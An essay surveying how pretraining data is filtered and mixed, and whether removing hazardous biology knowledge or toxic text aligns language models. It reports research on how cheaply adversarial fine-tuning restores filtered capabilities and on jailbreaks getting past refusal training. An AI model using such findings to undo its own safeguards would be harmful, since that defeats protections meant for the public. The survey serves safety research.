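# Pretraining data curation as a means of aligning language models, and whose values its filters encode

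## How pretraining data is selected and what counts as a lasting effect

Pretraining data curation means choosing the text a language model first learns from. Developers start from a copy of much of the public web, discard most of it, and decide how often the model will see the rest. They do this mainly to get a more capable model for the same money. Some researchers also treat it as a means of alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. A model may be unable to explain how to make a pathogen if it has never read how, and it may produce abuse more readily if it has read a lot of it. These choices also raise a political question, because whoever decides which text counts as good or harmful also decides whose writing the model learns from.

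### The stages of training

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers train the model on trillions of tokens, gradually adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next token better. Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, continues this process on a smaller set of better or more specialised text, such as mathematics, code and long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies and does not reliably act as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by first training it to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then rewarding the answers they prefer (preference optimisation and reinforcement learning).

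The stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects their sizes for two open models, SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives them for a newer and much larger model.

| Tokens in each stage | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 (7B) | K2-Horizon (375B) |
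|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 trillion | 5.9 trillion | 15.1 trillion |
| Midtraining | 3.2 trillion | 150 billion | about 1.9 trillion |
| Post-training | 37.5 billion | 45 billion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) |

Post-training thus supplies between 0.3% and 2% of the tokens. This imbalance is one reason to look for the source of a model's values in pretraining, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a small amount of late training can change behaviour a great deal.

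The boundaries between training stages are also loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase in between that is smaller than pretraining and larger than fine-tuning. The Olmo team kept question-and-answer and chat data out of pretraining and saved it for later stages. The K2 Team instead turned 32 million assistant conversations, some of them about safety, into plain text and included them in pretraining. A comparison of "pretraining" with "post-training" therefore depends on what a given developer put in each.

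### From web crawl to training mixture

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models that combined each year's public model designs with each year's public datasets, from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in model design. The training runs were tiny compared with commercial ones, but the result explains why developers put so much effort into the steps below.

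Pretraining data usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive holds around 250 billion pages and grows by three to five billion each month. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in so that people can study it. Whoever trains a model on the archive therefore has to decide what to do about harmful text.

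Developers first extract the text, stripping out menus, advertisements and footers. In *Pulpie*, Minhas and Nigam (2026) build an extraction tool and find that such material fills about 70% of the blocks on a typical page. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides the fullest public record of the steps that follow, with a count after almost every one.

The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents. It used a blocklist of web addresses to remove spam and adult sites, then applied rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive. A small classifier identified the language of each page, and the team kept only English, which left 38.8 billion documents. The team had therefore made two choices about content, excluding adult material and all other languages, before it assessed whether pages were well written.

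Next, the team deduplicated the data by removing exact copies, then near copies that differed only in a header or footer, and then long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents. One classifier scored their quality and another sorted them into 24 topics. The team then divided each topic into 20 quality bands, which made 480 groups. The final training mixture drew on 3.15 billion web pages, about one in eighty of those at the start. Filtering by rules and language, together with deduplication, accounted for most of the loss, but selection by topic and quality left out two thirds of the pages that remained.

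The order of these steps varies between projects. Marin's *The Language Modeling Pipeline*, a page of documentation from another open project, puts quality filtering before deduplication. The place of harm filtering also varies. Olmo 3 does much of it at the very beginning with an address blocklist, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed sexual content and scrubbed personal data from the whole corpus. The Beam report gives few details and says that filters for individual harms are still to come.

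The last step is choosing the mixture, meaning how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. Marin, which trains models in public at the organisation Open Athena, is a current example. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters and finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the pipeline behind the model.

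Datakit started from 152 open datasets holding 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Global deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens. Another pass removed documents that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, so that the model could not memorise the answers. Software then assigned each document to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands, giving 200 buckets. Most of the tokens came from a few large organisations, including the Allen Institute, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. Where those organisations had already filtered a dataset, Marin's data also reflects their judgements about what to keep.

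To decide how heavily to sample each bucket, the team trained just over 1,000 small proxy models, each on a different mixture, and tested them all. It then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the 200 sampling weights, and used it to guide the final weights. Olmo 3's version of this method used proxies of 30 million parameters, each trained on three billion tokens, and a set of tests that favours science, medicine, mathematics and code.

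The mixture is tuned to benchmark scores, so a topic gains or loses share according to whether it helps on those tests, and any effect on the model's manners or values is a by-product. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) notes more generally that the field currently defines a good dataset by the scores of the model trained on it.

Results from small models can also mislead. Of three candidate data mixtures for K2-Horizon, the team projected that the one that did best in models of 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and chat-style data helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while ordinary web text became more useful as models grew. The projected gap was only about two points on the benchmark average. But nearly every controlled experiment on values and curation uses small models, and the mixtures that produce the best behaviour in those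 models might also not be the best at larger scale.

A newer approach would replace both extraction and filtering with a language model. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives the model a written specification of useful training text, and the model either transforms each raw page into such text or discards it. From the same crawl, this yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtered dataset, and models trained on the result predict test text better. Small, fast models that imitate this model agree with it on 94.6% of decisions about what to discard. A developer can publish the specification and outsiders can argue with the values in it, which is harder to do with a classifier's weights.

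### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Albalak and colleagues break every selection method into a utility function *v*, which maps a document *x* to a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to determine what happens to the document. In the simplest case, the developer picks a threshold *t* and keeps *x* if *v(x)* > *t*.

A common type of quality classifier uses fastText. Developers collect examples of text they regard as good and a sample of ordinary web text. The program learns a weight for each word and short phrase according to which set it tends to appear in, and combines the weights in a new document into a score between 0 and 1. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mostly instructions and conversations with AI assistants, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so its quality score measures how closely a document resembles those texts.

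Where a filter sets its threshold matters as much as how it scores documents. The Olmo team ranked documents within each topic, so a page about sport competed only with other pages about sport. Marin's scorer (Marin, 2026) gives each document a single number, and the team set separate cut-offs for prose, code and mathematics. The K2 Team ran three classifiers and used the most favourable result, so a page could be kept even if two of them rated it poorly. With one classifier and one cut-off for everything, whole subjects can shrink without anyone intending it. *Organize the Web* (2025), the work behind Olmo 3's topic labels, examines how quality filters change the mix of topics as a side effect.

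Harm filters work in the same way, and when harmful documents are rare, they can flag more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 1% are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 million harmful documents and 49.5 million harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
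| Harmful | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harmless | 49.5 million | 940.5 million | 990 million |
| Total | 58.5 million | 941.5 million | 1 billion |

The filter catches 9 million of the 10 million harmful documents and misses the other million, so its recall, the share of harmful documents it catches, is 90%. It removes 58.5 million documents in total, so its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is about 15%. It removes more than five harmless documents for every harmful one.

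The filter's precision is low because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces many false flags. If 10% of the documents were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of 67%. To reach even 50% at the original base rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to about 0.9%, and raising the threshold to do so would normally let more harmful text through.

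Whether 15% precision is a problem depends on what the developer wants. The filter has cut the harmful share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1% while removing 5% of the harmless text, a loss that a developer with trillions of tokens can accept. The errors are a bigger problem when they are concentrated in one group's writing. Suppose a community wrote 1% of the harmless documents, and the filter removes 40% of those because it misclassifies the community's slang. Those four million documents would be only 8% of all the mistakes, so the overall error rate could still be 5%.

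In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classified pages from three web corpora and judged 2.1% to 4.1% of the text toxic. They classed a further 3.4% to 10.6% as topical, meaning that it discusses a harm without promoting it, as a news report or a suicide-prevention page does. Their classifier, HarmFormer, had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 for toxic text. But they had reduced the share of safe pages in the test set, so the precision would be lower on the open web. If a fifth of the test pages had been toxic, for instance, the same error rates would give a precision of just under half on a corpus where 3% is toxic. The classifier did much worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44 even on the test set. Overall, most of its false alarms were pages that only reported a harmful event.

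One remedy is to filter twice. The second pass can be slow and careful because it covers much less text. Mendu and colleagues built their hand-labelled evaluation set this way. They used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to cut a million pages to about 50,000 candidates, then drew 491 of those for experts to judge.

### What a curator can do with a document

Deleting a document is the bluntest and most common option. It removes whatever the model would have learned from it, which may include how to recognise harm as well as how to cause it.

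A curator can instead change how often the model sees a document. Olmo 3's developers had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained on 152 billion, so the model saw the average page between four and five times. They used only about two thirds of their Wikipedia text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset beat a single pass over the original dataset, which was ten times larger, provided the training settings were adapted. Showing the model more of one kind of text is called upsampling, and it can also involve creating new text of that kind. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, mostly written by other language models.

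NVIDIA, the chipmaker, describes a pipeline in which a language model rewrites low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia to save their useful information. Applying the same technique to harmful text is called recontextualisation, which keeps the information and surrounds it with an explanation of why it is harmful.

A curator can also label a document without changing its wording. Most labels in a pipeline only help developers sort their data. When developers use labels for alignment, they put them in the training text, for example as a marker before a toxic passage, so that the model learns to associate the marker with such passages. They can then ask the model for the kind of text that doesn't carry the marker.

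These actions differ in whether they target knowledge, which is what a model can state or do, or propensity, which is how it tends to behave when it has a choice. Deleting every account of a laboratory method is meant to limit knowledge. Rewriting those accounts with warnings leaves the knowledge in place and is meant to change propensity, as is adding stories in which an AI system declines to misuse what it knows.

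### Tests of durability

Researchers mean different things when they say that an effect of pretraining lasts. It helps to distinguish four tests, because an effect can pass one and fail another.

The mildest test of a lasting effect is to train two base models that differ only in their data, give both the same post-training, and check whether the difference is still there. Commercial models rarely allow this comparison. Beam's developers, for example, filtered the pretraining data but also trained a separate model for safety and merged its behaviour into the final one. Nobody can tell from the final model how much the filter contributed.

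Benign fine-tuning is a harder test of whether a safety effect lasts. Companies often adapt a finished model to a harmless task, which can accidentally weaken its safety behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trained models further on school mathematics problems, then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Models remained safer when the safety data had been introduced at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Such results may not carry over from one model to another. In *DataShield* (2026), the same set of harmless instructions severely damaged the safety of Qwen2.5 but did no obvious damage to that of Llama 3.

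In *No Safe Dose* (2026), fine-tuning image generators on only safe data raised the rate of unsafe images in every model. The rate rose by about nine percentage points even when the pretraining data had contained no unsafe images. Language models may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model pretrained on clean data will stay clean.

In adversarial fine-tuning, someone with access to a model's parameters deliberately trains it to restore what the developer removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered out text relevant to biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens. Results like this depend on the strength of the attack, however. *DETER* (2026) points to earlier work in which stronger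 fine-tuning settings greatly reduced the durability that others had reported. Its own test therefore tunes the attacker's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, and measures how much fine-tuning it takes to match a model trained on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise measures how much computation it takes to recover a lost capability. Such measurements are more useful to developers, who need to know how much effort an attack requires, since an attacker with enough data and money can presumably teach a model anything.

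The fourth test puts the model in situations unlike its training text. According to Albalak and colleagues, adding data around a desired region generally helps a model there, but models can struggle outside the regions their data covers. A model trained on stories about an honest chatbot may be honest in conversation, but it may not stay honest when it works as an agent, editing files under a deadline with no one asking it questions. The K2 Team evaluates safety in chat and in agentic work separately, so its results could show a difference between the two.

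An attacker should find it harder to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model than to change the model's propensities. To restore the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it, which may take a large body of specialist text. Changing a propensity may take only a small intervention, because the base model was usually trained on text about both good and bad conduct and can produce either. Post-training that teaches refusal has a similar weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the argument that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact. Evidence that filtered knowledge is hard to restore is therefore only weak evidence that curated values are hard to change.

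### The competing views

Researchers hold five different views on how to curate pretraining data. Some would remove text that teaches dangerous capabilities. Others would keep some toxic text, arguing that a model has to learn what toxicity is before later training can steer it away from it. A third group would rewrite or label harmful documents, hoping to keep the information without giving the model bad behavior to imitate. A fourth would leave the bad text mostly alone and add examples of well-behaved AI, because a base model's predictions of how an AI assistant acts come partly from text about AI in its training data. A fifth group thinks post-training determines a model's values, so curation matters mainly for capability. Several of these views are compatible. For example, a developer could remove information about pathogens and also add stories about honest assistants.

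Even if every filter worked as intended, the question of whose values the filters encode would remain. GPT-3's quality filter used books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good writing. FineWeb-Edu, a more recent dataset, favours pages that look educational, while the older C4 dataset excluded any page containing a word on a set list. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models to see what filters developers use, and found little research on how those filters affect groups vulnerable to discrimination. Often very few people make these choices. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), one engineer at Marin found most of the source data, ran the experiments that settled the mixture, and built the evaluations used to judge whether it was working.

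## The case for removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with weapons can train it to refuse, or try to keep it from learning the subject. The second approach appeals most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer can't recall the copies, monitor how people use them or block dangerous requests, and anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further.

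### Why ignorance might last

The argument for filtering builds on the "wrapper" finding mentioned earlier. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that a little more training on a related task restores the capabilities that the wrapper covers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the parameters once after a batch of text. If a model never learned the dangerous material, it has no hidden capability for further training to restore.

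The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses a question about bombs. How well this works depends on how much relevant text gets past the filter and how easily an attacker can supply the missing information.

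### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same design but different data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text with extra science and question-answering. The team replaced whatever it filtered out, so every model had the same amount of training.

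The team wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and used WMDP-Bio as a fairly harmless stand-in. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions, written by specialists, about biology that overlaps with weapons work. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which developers can use as examples of what to remove.

The team built a word list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of those papers, then dropping the terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. They flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The strong filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to a classifier and deleted only those that scored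 above a threshold, which reduced the share removed from midtraining to 4.96%. Even when the team used the classifier in both stages, filtering added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

The word list was deliberately crude. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. It included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so it probably also removed a good deal of ordinary medical text.

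A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions without knowing any biology, which made the filter's effect harder to measure. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when the team showed them the answer options without the questions. Such guessing could hide a filter's effect, since a filtered model may be as good at it as an unfiltered one. It could also make an attack look successful when the attacker had only made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

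The team therefore excluded the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. It also ran a separate test that never presents the options together. This test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

| Accuracy | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
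| All WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions guessable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability (average of four tests) | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the options were not shown together, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, both filtered models beat chance by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. Some knowledge may have got through the filter, or some of those questions may still be guessable. To test whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with the format, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

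Filtering barely changed the models' general ability. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strong filter and stayed almost the same with the weak one. But the models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that could use such knowledge skillfully.

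### The fine-tuning attacks

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a leading post-training method. It trains small additional sets of weights that scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text while preserving its processing of harmless text. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering was slightly better when the options were not shown together.

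The difference appeared under adversarial fine-tuning, where the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps. Each attack made two full passes over the WMDP papers, or 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies, in which the longest attack was 3,000 steps. They report that the filtered models outperformed the post-training methods by more than a factor of ten.

The team also tested benign fine-tuning by training the models on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

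The filtered models did worse against an attack that directly alters a model's internal activity while it answers. The attack raised their multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when the options were not shown together. The team suspects that it improved the models' guessing. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against this attack than either method alone. Training on false biology gave no convincing extra protection.

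O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is durable only against precise knowledge, not propensities such as toxicity. Their main experiment tested only knowledge.

### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported a 33% relative reduction in accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge.

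Filtering lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, on four-option questions where guessing gives 25%. The margin above chance fell by one third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model already performed poorly on this material, so the experiment could not show a large effect. At the chosen threshold, the team found no significant loss in science, mathematics, code, prose or general knowledge.

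The experiment is more informative about how to choose a filter. The team tested its classifiers on synthetic documents written by language models. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. But when the team combined the two in a two-step filter, a model pretrained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A classifier's score on a convenient test set can therefore be a poor guide to how filtering with it will affect a model.

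Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work. Their result supports the claim that filtering can reduce knowledge with little downside, but provides no evidence that the reduction lasts.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both teams deleted whole documents, which is a problem when the relevant information is scattered. A long article about a hospital may contain one paragraph of medical detail, and a developer who filters by document must either keep that paragraph or lose the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents.

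Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier to flag individual tokens, and they tried two ways of handling flagged tokens. In loss masking, a flagged token stays in the text as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. Removal is more thorough, but the gaps it leaves can make the surrounding sentences harder to follow.

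Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They judged success mainly by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a given kind of text. For the same increase in loss on medical text, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

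Both methods became more effective as models grew, and the gap between them was widest in the largest models. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. After instruction training, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their written answers contained errors such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria.

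These results depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering considerably less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this also weakens the model in other subjects. Accurate labels may be especially hard to get for weapons research, where judging what is dangerous takes expertise. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the trend they found in small models.

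One objection to filtering is that a model has to understand a subject to recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

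Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can learn to separate words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This should work for a subject with its own vocabulary but is less likely to work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss one and refuse the other.

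Token removal also resisted adversarial fine-tuning better than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford compared both with RMU, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. For the largest models, restoring medical loss to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Document filtering's advantage over RMU was far smaller than the advantage O'Brien and colleagues reported for filtering over circuit breaking.

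*DETER*, from the Swiss university EPFL, repeats the comparison with its own models. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to undo document filtering. Token filtering raised this to 230,000. The EPFL team then used the removed documents as negative examples, taking one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting them. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as for document filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the amount of text in the model's pretraining.

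### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

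O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information may gain little from having a model repeat it. This is reasonable for simple facts, but less convincing for a capable model that can explain a paper to a novice, combine it with other papers and help when something goes wrong. Many models now routinely search the web, so a user may not have to find the paper.

The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could give only approved researchers access to a database of the filtered-out material. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. They found that a developer could produce the capable model by training the filtered one further on the missing material. The developer can then limit who uses the capable model, as long as its parameters stay private.

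### What it costs to restore the knowledge

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Oxford and others. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. Scientists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

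Filtering out viral proteins made models worse at predicting them but left performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size. On a test of predicting mutations, the unfiltered models improved considerably from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences it had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cost 47 to 79 US dollars.

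Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same extra training was still clearly better, but the result suggests that an attacker may be able to recover part of a filtered capability using only data that the filter allowed. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, likewise reports joint research in which harmful knowledge could persist in filtered biological models and be recovered with common techniques.

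The attacks on the protein models and in *Deep Ignorance* used similar amounts of computing, so the two findings only appear to contradict each other. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 13 billion billion operations, and the largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering durable because it far outlasted other safeguards. The protein team calls it fragile because almost anyone could afford to reverse it, and estimates that one run of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms.

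The teams also differ on what those 10,000 steps achieved. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models resisted throughout the attack, whereas the protein team cites the same run as an upper estimate of what it takes to recover the lost performance. On either reading, computing costs alone would not stop a competent attacker, although they might deter someone who has never fine-tuned a model.

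O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting the data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The $200,000 is only a rough guide, because it also paid for writing the test, which an attacker doesn't need. For proteins this obstacle hardly exists, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. The protein study leaves out the cost of finding and preparing them, and acknowledges that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of data.

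The choice of test probably explains part of the difference too. Researchers attacked the protein and medical models by training them on the same kind of material they then used to measure recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which may take much less text than learning enough facts to answer questions. This could help explain why 100,000 tokens were enough to undo document filtering in *DETER*, while O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance through 305 million. Medicine is also broader and less technical than the biology in WMDP-Bio, and it appears in all kinds of ordinary text, so a filtered model may already know much of what it needs.

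The evidence on model size is mixed. The protein team found that larger models needed more data to restore the removed knowledge, even as a share of the original training data. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. The protein team trained all its models on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. None of the models in these published attacks had more than 7 billion parameters, so nobody can say with much confidence how much data it would take to restore the knowledge in models a hundred times larger.

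Filtering therefore seems most useful when the missing information is hard to find or takes expertise to put together. If an attacker can download it from a public database, the filter may delay them by less than a day. The protein team recommends controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models. Its results give some reason to think this could help, since models trained without data on one family of viruses did not readily compensate by learning from other families. Researchers do not yet know how much protection scarce data would give a language model, and to test this directly they would have to assemble the dangerous material themselves.

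## The case for keeping some toxic text

Toxic language, unlike specialist biology, consists mostly of ordinary words that a model will learn anyway. A developer who filters it out is trying to change how the model tends to behave, and some researchers think this can backfire. They accept that a model trained on cleaner text produces less abuse, but argue that it is also worse at recognising abuse, and that this makes it harder to steer away from abuse in post-training.

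### Producing toxicity and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the first two of these effects. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of two public datasets, C4 and the Pile, that differed in age, sources or filtering. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, research papers and code. The toxicity filter used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be profane, insulting or threatening. The team deleted every document above a chosen score and trained a new model on the rest.

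The team measured toxic generation by prompting each model with openings likely to draw out abuse and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, then testing it on new ones. They also fine-tuned and tested the models on question answering. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the model trained on the full dataset.

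| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Removing about a quarter of the data cut toxic generation by 35% but reduced the models' ability to recognize toxic text by less than 2%. At the strictest filter setting, the loss in recognition came mostly from DynaHate, a set of examples designed to fool classifiers. Accuracy on its hardest round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell by only about one point. The recognition deficit remained even though the models had been fine-tuned on the task, but this is only the mildest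 test of whether it lasts.

Filtering also leaves a model less text to learn from, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the fall in question-answering performance. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in recognizing toxic text, because recognition improved by 1.8% when they used a quality filter to discard more than half of C4.

The quality filter kept documents that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Its mildest setting, which removed 9% of the data, improved question answering by 2.5% but raised toxic generation by 7.3%. Stricter settings raised toxic generation by around 10%. One likely reason is that well-written text can be abusive or explicit. In the Pile, books scored well on quality and also had the most profanity and sexual content. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the *best* documents from C4 also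 raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

The team generally trained one model per setting, so the small differences deserve some caution. Its two reported sets of scores for the full C4 dataset differ by 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests. The steady trend across thresholds is better evidence than any single score.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text and deal with toxic output later. Their results support this advice only if the later methods work well, because filtering greatly reduced toxic output and only slightly weakened recognition. A company that needs a moderation tool could also train a separate classifier on toxic text and keep that text out of its general model's training data.

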